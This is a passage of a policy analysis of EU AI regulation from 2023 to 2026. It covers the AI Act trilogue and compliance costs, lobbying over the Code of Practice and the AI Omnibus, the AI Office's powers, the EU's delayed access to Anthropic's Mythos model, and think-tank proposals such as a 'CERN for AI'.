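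ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reports that more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models, and over 80% wanted the companies that create them to be legally liable for damage. The alternative was to shift the blame to users and to the small and medium-sized businesses that distribute the models, which few people would choose. The poll gave politicians some justification for supporting regulation, but it is weak evidence of how much voters cared.

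Other organisations wrote open letters, including two issued on 26 November. *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), from Atomium-EISMD, a group concerned with science, media and democracy, told the leaders of the three countries that their representatives' pushback was misguided. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) accused the governments of representing "non-European interests", so by then each side was accusing the other of serving America.

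Business was divided too. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed lighter rules for start-ups but wanted independent assessors to check the dominant developers. The German AI Association (2023), whose chairman and chief executive had signed the June letter, on 30 November welcomed efforts to find a compromise between the governments and Parliament.

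### What compliance would have cost

Just before the final trilogue, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated how much Parliament's version of the act would cost a developer. It measured a model's size by the number of calculations used to train it, and counted three costs: extra testing by the developer's own staff, testing by outsiders, and documentation and quality management. For the smallest model, it assumed five extra staff paid San Francisco salaries for three months.

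The compliance costs below are the sums of these items.

| Calculations in training | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP or more face stricter duties than those under negotiation. But its figures also confirm that the duties burden smaller developers more. Investment is 33 times as high for the largest model as for the smallest, while the compliance cost is less than twice as high, so the smaller developer spends 19 times as large a share of its investment on compliance.

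The estimate probably understates the shares because it counts the full price of the chips, although a developer can rent them or use them for several models. Zenner had put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Compliance would be about 1% of that, which is still very little.

The costs this estimate leaves out could matter more. The Future Society assumed that developers already did much of what Parliament wanted, but a Stanford University study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that they largely did not comply with the proposed requirements and disclosed especially little about copyrighted data and energy use. The estimate also excludes delays and lawsuits, although the complaints in the June letter covered liability as well as compliance costs.

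None of the six developers that The Future Society found above 10²⁴ was European, so its estimate is strong evidence that OpenAI could afford the rules but only indirect evidence about Mistral. A bill of €0.82 million would have been less than 1% of the money Mistral had just raised, but about 16% of the funds of a start-up with €5 million. DIGITALEUROPE's €300,000 figure also concerned small firms, and the association supported limiting the duties on foundation models to transparency. The two estimates hardly conflict, because they concern companies of very different sizes, and together they make a good case for two tiers of rules.

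### The December compromise

Parliament and Council reached a deal on 8 December after 36 hours of negotiations. The final text drops the separate category of foundation models and regulates general-purpose AI models in two tiers.

All providers of such models have to keep technical documentation, give downstream companies the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

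Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They have to report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

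The choice of threshold greatly affected how many models faced the stricter duties. The Future Society had counted ten private-sector models above 10²⁴ but only two above 10²⁵, and it was unsure about one of the two. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 qualified. Mistral and Aleph Alpha therefore escaped the stricter duties for the time being, but would face them if they trained a model above the threshold.

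The three governments did not get self-regulation and had to accept the two tiers they had opposed. But the final law was milder than the October plan, which would have required independent auditors to check the most capable models regularly. Under the law, providers can do much of the testing themselves. The governments' resistance is the most obvious explanation, though Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against outside checks.

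Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final text perfectly manageable, and Andrulis said it was fine after "significant improvements on the finish line".

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Green MEPs asked the Commission whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that, according to many people involved in the talks, the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing it for them. Microsoft gained from Mistral's success whether or not the two had a secret arrangement. The deal weakened the claim that lighter rules for Mistral would make Europe independent, because the company still needed an American cloud to reach its customers.

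### How common the appeal to national interest is

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often this kind of argument appears in debates on AI regulation. The paper examines how the industry steers regulation to its own benefit and how companies and governments justify this. The researchers read 100 news articles, drawing 25 at random from a collection they had built and taking 75 from Reuters, covering three periods around international AI summits. The first period included the AI Act trilogue.

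Two researchers coded each article separately and then settled their differences. Justifications for weaker rules appeared in 49 articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. "National interest" came third, just ahead of competitiveness, which appeared in 12%. The "national interest" category covered warnings about falling behind other countries, the "AI race" and threats to national security.

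The ranking is rough because the top four are only a few articles apart and Birhane and colleagues chose the smaller collection for its articles on capture. The category also combines American fears of China with European fears of America. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether any of these arguments changed a law. They counted appeals to national interest only when they were used to justify capture, so FLI's use of the same appeal in favour of regulation would not appear in their figures.

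## Defending the rules after adoption: the Code of Practice and the AI Omnibus

AI safety groups had to defend the AI Act twice after it became law. The first contest was over the Code of Practice, and they were fairly well equipped for it because outside experts wrote the drafts and much of the argument was technical. The second was over the AI Omnibus, the Commission's proposal to delay and amend parts of the Act. The outcome depended on votes in Parliament and on what national governments wanted for their manufacturers, so small teams of specialists had much less to offer.

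### Who wrote the Code

The AI Act says little about which dangers developers of models with systemic risk should test for, or how. The Commission wanted the Code to fill this gap. Its new AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed 13 independent experts, who led four working groups and wrote the drafts between September 2024 and July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

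The chairs included Marietje Schaake, a former liberal MEP, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed FLI's 2023 open letter calling for a pause. AI safety groups therefore did not have to convince every drafter that humans might lose control of an advanced model.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that more than 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in helping to draft the Code of Practice, and that the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. The participants included FLI, The Future Society, SaferAI and the AI policy think tank Pour Demain. These groups broadly wanted firm duties on severe risks and testing by people outside the company. FLI had asked for outside assessment in 2022, and negotiators had considered independent auditors in October 2023 before dropping the idea.

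### Separate workshops for developers

Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. Mistral was also invited. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the AI Office promised to share the minutes but did not.

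Everyone else attended large online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never received one. Its secretary general wrote down names as they appeared on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when officials said just minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19.

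Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a partnership award from Microsoft, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large developers, and the biggest technology companies were paying members of the think tank CEPS. Insiders described the consultants' work as mostly organisational, but it included summarising written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have seriously misled the drafters, though the investigation gives no example of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest.

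The Commission and the AI Office had not answered the investigators' questions by publication. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. They did in the large meetings, but Google also had access to the private workshops. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

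The drafters also had a practical reason to listen to developers. A voluntary code that no developer signed would have been nearly useless, so they had to find out what developers would refuse to accept. Companies could therefore threaten not to sign, which nobody else could do. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation.

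### The dispute over systemic risks

The list of systemic risks determined what developers would have to test for. Fortune tracked changes to the list through the first three drafts, and the table adds the list from the final Code.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Threats to elections and democracy | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | mandatory | mandatory, including disinformation | mandatory |
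| Second draft, December 2024 | mandatory | mandatory, as large-scale manipulation | mandatory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | optional | optional | mandatory |
| Final Code, July 2025 | developer considers whether its model poses the risk | the same, but testing for harmful manipulation is mandatory | mandatory |

The second draft of the Code introduced a category of additional risks that developers could merely consider. Google and Microsoft then used identical wording in their lobbying papers to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved into that category, and the change appeared in the third draft.

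That is unusually good evidence of coordinated lobbying, but the drafters may also have had a legal reason. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as the largest one, so discrimination fits this definition poorly. Helping a beginner make a biological weapon fits it much better.

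On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, to protest that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow a law through a code of practice. They included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs; Axel Voss and a former EPP colleague; and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Spanish Council Presidency. Fortune published the letter in full.

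The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused how a model is classified with what its developer must assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether it counts as having systemic risk. Once it does, they wrote, its developer must assess all the systemic harms that the Act covers, including those to democracy and fundamental rights. The Act's recitals support this reading by giving discrimination as an example, but its definition of systemic risk supports the companies. The negotiators had agreed to both passages, so they were partly responsible for the ambiguity.

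A spokesperson told Fortune that the Commission would respond in due course and would not take a position until the final draft. Benifei, who had met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter, was optimistic that they would reverse the changes.

They did so only in part. Under the final Code, every signatory with a systemic-risk model must test for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, but it decides for itself whether its model poses any. The letter may have helped to bring back the duty to look for these other risks.

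The result was better for AI safety groups than for digital-rights groups. Assessing the dangers that AI safety groups worry about most stayed mandatory throughout. These groups also recovered some of what they had lost in the 2023 trilogue, because signatories to the Code agree to have qualified outside evaluators assess their models. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

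Industry seems to have put most of its effort into opposing the copyright chapter. A representative of a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" resistance on copyright. AI safety groups were probably helped by their expertise and a sympathetic chair, but also by asking for something the companies minded less.

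OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed the Code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### The Commission reopens the law

On 9 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the final Code, 43 associations asked it not to delay or reopen the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission*. (EDRi is the European Digital Rights network.) The associations' *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) also cited strong criticism of the Code from the working group that monitors the Act's implementation.

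The Commission proposed the Omnibus anyway, on 19 November. It had a reasonable case for some delay. The rules on high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards for meeting them were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce them. According to a summary by the Council of the EU, the Commission wanted to tie the start date to the availability of standards and extend to mid-sized companies some of the relief small ones already had.

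Other parts of the proposal had little to do with late standards. Under the 2024 law, a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it works in a high-risk field such as recruitment, but it must then list the system in a public database, where it is open to scrutiny. The Commission wanted to drop this duty. Access Now, a digital-rights group, found in the Commission's own working document that the expected saving was €100 on average.

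European AI companies mostly welcomed the plan. In October, the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) had complained that overlapping digital laws raised costs for start-ups and made it harder for them to compete worldwide. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* called the proposal a necessary step and cited the Commission's forecast of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029.

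### Products under two sets of rules

The hardest dispute was over AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. For example, a factory robot may use AI to stop when a person comes too close. Because a failure could seriously injure someone, the Act treats that AI as high-risk if the robot needs an outside safety check.

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws in two groups. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and, originally, machinery, the Act's high-risk requirements apply to manufacturers directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the requirements apply only after the EU has written them into the product law.

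Manufacturers wanted to move everything to Section B. The *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) warned that overlapping paperwork and assessments could delay certification and slow new products. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) said this was not deregulation, because the requirements would still apply through each product's own law. Whether that is true depends on when and how well the EU rewrites those laws. If the EU were slow, the robot's AI would have no specific rules in the meantime.

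MLex's *Safety bodies, experts warn against softening EU AI Act's overlap* (2026) reports that on 11 March 2026, AI safety organisations and experts, including some who worked on the Act's technical standards, warned Parliament against softening the requirements for products with their own safety laws, such as toys and factory equipment. These products matter to groups that fear catastrophe because the Act's high-risk requirements are its main tests of whether an AI system is accurate, robust and under human control, and an exemption for one industry would have encouraged others to ask for their own.

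A much broader coalition made the same request on 8 April. Doctors, hospitals, consumer groups, rights groups, Pour Demain and product-testing bodies signed the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They warned that the change would complicate the rules by requiring amendments to around twelve other EU laws. The testing bodies also had a commercial interest, since manufacturers pay them to assess products.

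Rights groups made more demands. On 15 April, 41 organisations and experts signed EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), which asked the EU to reject the Omnibus. They defended the public database and the power of fundamental-rights bodies, such as equality authorities, to demand documents directly from companies and public institutions. They also opposed the change to Annex I, especially for medical AI. FLI, The Future Society, SaferAI and Pour Demain did not sign the letter.

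### The EPP's partners

The EPP could find support for cutting the rules among groups to its left and right. It wanted lighter rules for all industrial sectors, while the liberals of Renew wanted broad exemptions for industrial AI and for AI that businesses sell to each other, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. The national-conservative ECR also wanted cuts. Arba Kokalari of the EPP and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara led Parliament's work on the file.

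The ECR voted for the compromise in committee but complained that it did not do enough for competitiveness, according to ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*. It had also proposed that the Commission keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers, an idea in line with Corporate Europe Observatory's aims, but the committees rejected it.

On 26 March 2026 Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. MEPs replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates and backed moving all Section A products to Section B.

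Campaigners had expected the EPP to rely on the far right, as it had to pass an omnibus on corporate sustainability rules. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory warned early in 2026 that the same could happen with digital rules. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reports his organisation's finding that Meta had met MEPs from the ECR, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations 38 times since the 2024 election, after meeting a far-right MEP only once in the whole previous term. In the week of 8 December 2025 alone it met four, mostly about the Commission's digital omnibus proposals.

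The increase is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. Until November 2023 most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings, so an unknown number from the previous term are missing. These groups also have more seats now, so a company that wants to win a vote has reason to meet them. Meta did not comment. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, denied that its meetings with far-right MEPs had increased, and the Commission rejected the claim that large technology companies had shaped its proposal.

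The EPP did not need the far right's votes in March. Based on the seat counts of July 2024, at least 194 votes in favour came from outside the EPP and the three groups to its right, even if every member of those four groups voted yes. But the possibility of a right-wing majority may still have influenced the text. Social Democrats who refused to compromise with the EPP risked deeper cuts being passed without them, which may have made some of them more willing to accept cuts.

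### From the failed trilogue to the final law

National governments were less united than Parliament. MLex's *EU countries maintain diverging views on AI Act interplay with sectoral laws* reports that Germany and Italy supported Parliament's plan for product laws, while many others objected. On 28 April the trilogue broke up over this question after 12 hours. In a statement carried by The Indian Express, the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak said that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared for the rules faced chaos.

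The deadline helped those who opposed the exemptions. Without a deal by 2 August 2026, most of the high-risk rules would have started on their original date, which industry wanted to avoid. This is the most likely reason why supporters of a wholesale move to Section B accepted a deal on 7 May that moved only machinery.

The table compares the main provisions of the final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), with what the groups had defended.

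| What they defended | Who defended it | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act requirements for products | AI safety, rights, consumer and medical groups | stay for most products, but machinery moves to Section B |
| Public database | rights groups | stays, with less information |
| Direct access to documents for fundamental-rights bodies | rights groups | requests go through the authority that supervises the product |
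| No delay to high-risk rules | rights and consumer groups | 16 months' delay for uses such as recruitment, 12 for AI in products |

The law partly addresses the fear of a gap for machinery. The Commission must write the AI requirements into the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules start for other products. For those other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's requirements there.

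Parliament also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the Commission had not proposed this. MEPs who wanted to ease the rules for business were evidently willing to add one against a harm that voters could easily understand.

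Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026). The EPP almost certainly backed it, since one of its own members had helped negotiate it. Most of the support lost since March seems to have turned into abstentions, but the totals don't show which groups abstained. The three groups to the EPP's right had 187 seats in July 2024, and the Social Democrats and Greens together had 189, so either bloc could have supplied most of the abstentions. The groups on the right may have wanted deeper cuts, while the Social Democrats and Greens may have thought the cuts went too far.

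The outcome disappointed people on both sides. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the Act's demands on high-risk AI as excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) concludes that the Omnibus weakened the Act and will encourage industry to reopen other digital laws. EDRi is right to worry about the precedent, since the EU changed some of the Act's most important rules before they had applied. But industry got much less than Parliament had voted for in March.

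### Why competitiveness now favoured fewer rules

FLI's 2022 economic argument had worked because somebody had to do the compliance work, and MEPs could shift more of it to American developers. They couldn't do the same with the Omnibus, because a German machine-tool maker is responsible for the safety of its own machines and no American developer can do all of that work for it. The simplest way for lawmakers to help such a company was to give it fewer duties or more time.

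Industry took advantage of this. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* described manufacturers as subject to two or even three layers of regulation, and cited estimates that compliance costs the EU economy around €500 billion a year. That figure covers far more than AI, so it is almost no evidence of what the AI Act costs. But manufacturers have factories and workers in many MEPs' constituencies, and they were describing costs they would have to pay themselves.

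Defenders of the Act kept using the language of European independence. The coalition of 8 April wrote that trust in a coherent law mattered when the EU wanted to strengthen its "technological sovereignty". Van Sparrentak spoke up for European companies that had already prepared. These arguments are sensible, but the benefit they describe is general and comes later, whereas an exemption immediately saves a particular company money.

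The same reasoning helps to explain why the duties on general-purpose AI models survived. The final law does not change the articles that set out those duties and the fines for breaking them, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that they continue to apply as planned. Most of the companies subject to these duties are American, so European manufacturers had little reason to oppose them. But the US mission to the EU pushed for a pause in implementing the Act in April 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory.

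The model duties may have survived for other reasons. They had applied since August 2025, and developers already had a Code that explained them, so the complaint about missing standards did not fit them. MEPs may also have been reluctant to appear to obey Washington. The duties' survival is therefore weak evidence that AI safety groups had lobbied well for them.

The Omnibus even strengthened one protection that FLI had wanted for downstream companies. If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to cooperate with that company. The European Parliament and Council of the EU specified that this includes sharing technical documentation and known weaknesses and giving access for testing, and they added fines for providers that refuse. They also extended a related duty to suppliers of AI models. However, a provider that clearly rules out high-risk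 uses of its system still does not have to hand over the documentation.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

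The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to the AI. A company that does not cooperate may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

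The law provides for adequate resources for the AI Office but sets no amount, leaving that to the EU's normal budget procedure. The New Indian Express reported that by October 2026 the office had about 125 staff, not all of whom work on enforcement, and that the EU had sent companies more than 30 requests for information. Benifei said the staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin also thought the office needed far more people and technical expertise.

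More staff would not solve every problem. After US export-control orders, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an EU official admitted this could happen again.

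## From protecting European firms to building European AI capacity

### The wait for Mythos

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public, because the model was so good at finding software security flaws that criminals could have used it to break into computer systems. It limited the preview to about 200 organisations, including the US government (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The EU wanted its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to test the model too.

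Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, after lobbying by the EU. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the two sides then argued for months over the kind of access. Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*.

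In June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order shut ENISA out, although some early testers, such as the security company Dragos, kept access to the preview. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported that the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations late that month. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

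ENISA helps defend computer systems and does not enforce the AI Act, so the delay did not directly block an investigation. But the delay exposed a weakness in the Act, which covers models that companies put on the EU market. If a developer or its government keeps a model out of Europe, the AI Office has little to inspect, even though criminals could still use that model against European hospitals. An American company that received conflicting orders from Brussels and Washington would almost certainly obey Washington.

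It is less clear that a European rival to Anthropic would have helped. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was among the first organisations outside the United States to try the original Mythos. This was probably because it is good at testing, since it does not develop competing models. OpenAI had already given the EU access to its cybersecurity model in May, so a company could cooperate when it wanted to and Washington did not object. But according to Business Standard's source, the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either, so its expertise did not guarantee continued access.

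### A "CERN for AI"

Well before Mythos, some groups worried about AI risk had begun to appeal to European autonomy in a new way. The Future of Life Institute had argued in 2022 that rules for large models would protect small European firms. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wanted Europe to build such models itself, in a shared public laboratory.

CFG named its proposal after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already called for something similar, and earlier proposals had mostly concerned the use of AI in science. CFG published its first report on 4 September 2024, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*. In it, Pataki, Reddel and colleagues asked the incoming commissioners for an action plan. Von der Leyen, their most important reader,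 already liked the idea, which made lobbying for it much easier than asking for unwelcome rules.

In early 2025, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues published the detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*. It proposed an institution that would study how to make AI reliable and how it works internally. The institution would also scale up promising methods into leading general-purpose systems, develop applications for social problems, and work on hardware.

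Its research would run on two tracks. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, as they do at agencies modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency. In-house teams would do the work that needed secrecy or close cooperation. The legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, a partnership the EU can set up under its treaties. The first members would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, along with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

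CFG estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and companies, with some from licences and renting out computing power. That is a huge sum for a public laboratory, but at €10 billion to €12 billion a year it is about a seventh of the $80 billion that Microsoft alone planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

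Petropoulos and colleagues answered this by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just produced an impressive model with fairly modest resources, as a sign that the richest developer would not necessarily win. Two of them, Alex Petropoulos and Daan Juijn, later helped to write a scenario that treats this reading of DeepSeek as a European delusion. By then DeepSeek was at least six months behind the leading American models and short of computing power. The plan's weakest part was therefore its case for catching up cheaply, which Petropoulos and Juijn seem to have given up.

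The safety conditions mostly concern who supervises the laboratory. A board of member countries' representatives would protect its mission. Two independent boards of experts would give public feedback, one on whether the work still served that mission and the other on scaling up and deploying models. But the member countries would have the final say, so governments that had spent €30 billion and were waiting for results could overrule a warning from the experts, although they would have to do so in public.

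The acknowledgements list 14 people who gave input or feedback, but no funder. The 14 include a Google DeepMind employee and Eva Maydell, the EPP member who drafted the industry committee's opinion on the AI Act. Maydell's involvement shows that CFG could get a hearing in the EPP for a proposal to build AI, though it does not mean that she endorsed the plan. The EPP calls for European infrastructure in its own digital policy, so she could discuss the plan without opposing colleagues, which Axel Voss had to do over liability.

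CFG also combined appeals to safety and autonomy in its public campaign. On its *CERN for AI* page, it promised a global centre for AI safety research that would also ensure Europe's "strategic independence". In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki quoted Mario Draghi's warning that Europe could become totally dependent on models developed abroad.

The Commission responded with something more modest: RAISE, a shared resource for scientists who use AI. In a submission to the Commission, the Centre for Future Generations argued that RAISE could become the research hub of the Centre's larger plan if the Commission designed it well. An opinion article in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, complained that the EU's initiatives fell far short of a real CERN for AI.

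The name "CERN for AI" may have made its supporters seem closer to agreement than they were. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI and one of the people CFG thanked, listed questions that even a definition of the term leaves open. They include the project's goals, which countries would join, why companies would take part, and whether to start afresh or build on existing firms. A scientist who wants computing time and a minister who wants a European ChatGPT can both support a CERN for AI until they have to decide how to spend its budget. In October 2026, Benifei was still calling for a publicly funded one, The New Indian Express reported.

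### Cheaper things to build

CFG also proposed less expensive projects. In *Three openings for Europe in the global AI ecosystem*, Pataki criticised governments for funding small copies of ChatGPT in their own languages. Google had spent $191 million training Gemini Ultra, while the Dutch government was putting €13.5 million into a Dutch model. ChatGPT already worked in 22 of the EU's 24 official languages. Pataki thought Europe should either pool its money in a CERN for AI or stop pretending to compete.

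Pataki's other two suggestions were specialised models and an AI assurance industry of companies that audit AI systems and help customers use them safely. European firms such as Novo Nordisk in medicine and SAP in business software have valuable data for specialised models. Pataki put the cost of training AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, at only $1 million. That figure leaves out years of research and the data that other scientists had collected. AlphaFold 3 shows that a specialised model can be cheap to train, but it came from Google DeepMind, so it is little evidence that Europe has an advantage in making one.

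AI safety groups have a political reason to want an assurance industry, because auditors make money from strict rules and would lobby to keep them, as product-testing bodies did during the Omnibus. But auditors also depend on the companies that pay them, so they may prefer rules that require a lot of paperwork to rules that products often fail.

### The report on artificial general intelligence

In December 2025 CFG and RAND Europe, the European arm of an American research organisation, published *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025). Four of its 11 authors were from CFG and three from RAND. Negele and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and thought it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

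The EPP's digital paper had not mentioned losing control of AI, and many politicians would have found the idea strange. Negele and colleagues approached loss of control through power and dependence, warning that Europe might have to choose between relying heavily on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal. European developers were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, and Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The report also covered arms races and the possibility of power shifting to AI systems themselves, but a reader could accept most of its conclusions without believing that AI might escape human control.

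Negele and colleagues mainly recommended that von der Leyen commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Draghi's report on competitiveness. The report would cover how Europe could gain from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions could cope with rapid change, and how Europe could help keep the world stable. They also wanted EU institutions to become better at following progress in AI.

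This is a sensible request for a small group to make, since it needs only one person's decision. An official report can also make a subject respectable, as Draghi's did for complaints about Europe's weak technology industry. But a second report like his might conclude that Europe should build as fast as possible, and the recommendation includes no safety rule that would still apply if it did.

### "Europe 2031"

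*Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, tells the story of Europe's decline through Caroline, a fictional Commission official, and Christian, a German founder in California. The events are real up to June 2026 and invented after that.

In the fictional part, Europe chooses the wrong kind of sovereignty. The EU requires critical public services to use only European cloud and AI software by 2032. In 2027 hackers get hold of a model as capable as Mythos, and the agencies that bought only European defences suffer most. By 2031 Washington is threatening to cut Europe off from American AI unless it gives up control of ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

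Looking back, Caroline thinks Europe should have created "Special Compute Zones", where companies could get permits for data centres in three months instead of two years, and invited American companies to build there. It should have aimed for tens of gigawatts of capacity and 15% to 20% of the world's computing power within five years. The scenario gives no total cost, because American companies would have paid for much of the construction. Europe should also have formed a coalition with other countries that control parts of the AI supply chain, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and the UK.

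To raise its share of the world's computing power from 5% to between 15% and 20% in five years, Europe would have to expand its capacity by a factor of about 2.5 every year. This assumes that the world total doubles every year, which is slightly faster than Caroline assumes. The total would then be 32 times as large after five years, so Europe would need 32 times its present capacity just to keep its 5% share, and 96 to 128 times to reach the target.

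The zones come with no safety conditions. Caroline wants to "strip out every bureaucratic obstacle" and describes the choice as suspending the rules for one sector to save Europe's social model everywhere else. Juijn and colleagues connect this to safety only indirectly, when Caroline says she would have slowed AI down if she could, and that with real leverage Europe might have forced the United States and China to slow down too, or at least to talk.

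The story shows how far the autonomy argument had moved since 2022, when its purpose was to place duties on American developers. Here it justifies welcoming them with fewer rules. Because the writers chose the outcome, the story is not evidence that European procurement rules would cause a disaster. Nor does it show that they influenced the Commission, which had already proposed zones for faster construction in its June 2026 package on technological sovereignty.

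### Parliament asks for autonomy and a treaty

Mythos made building European AI a popular cause in Parliament. In May 2026, MEPs called on the EU to invest in European alternatives to models such as Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. A resolution on trade that month called for public contracts to favour EU-based providers in critical services, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*.

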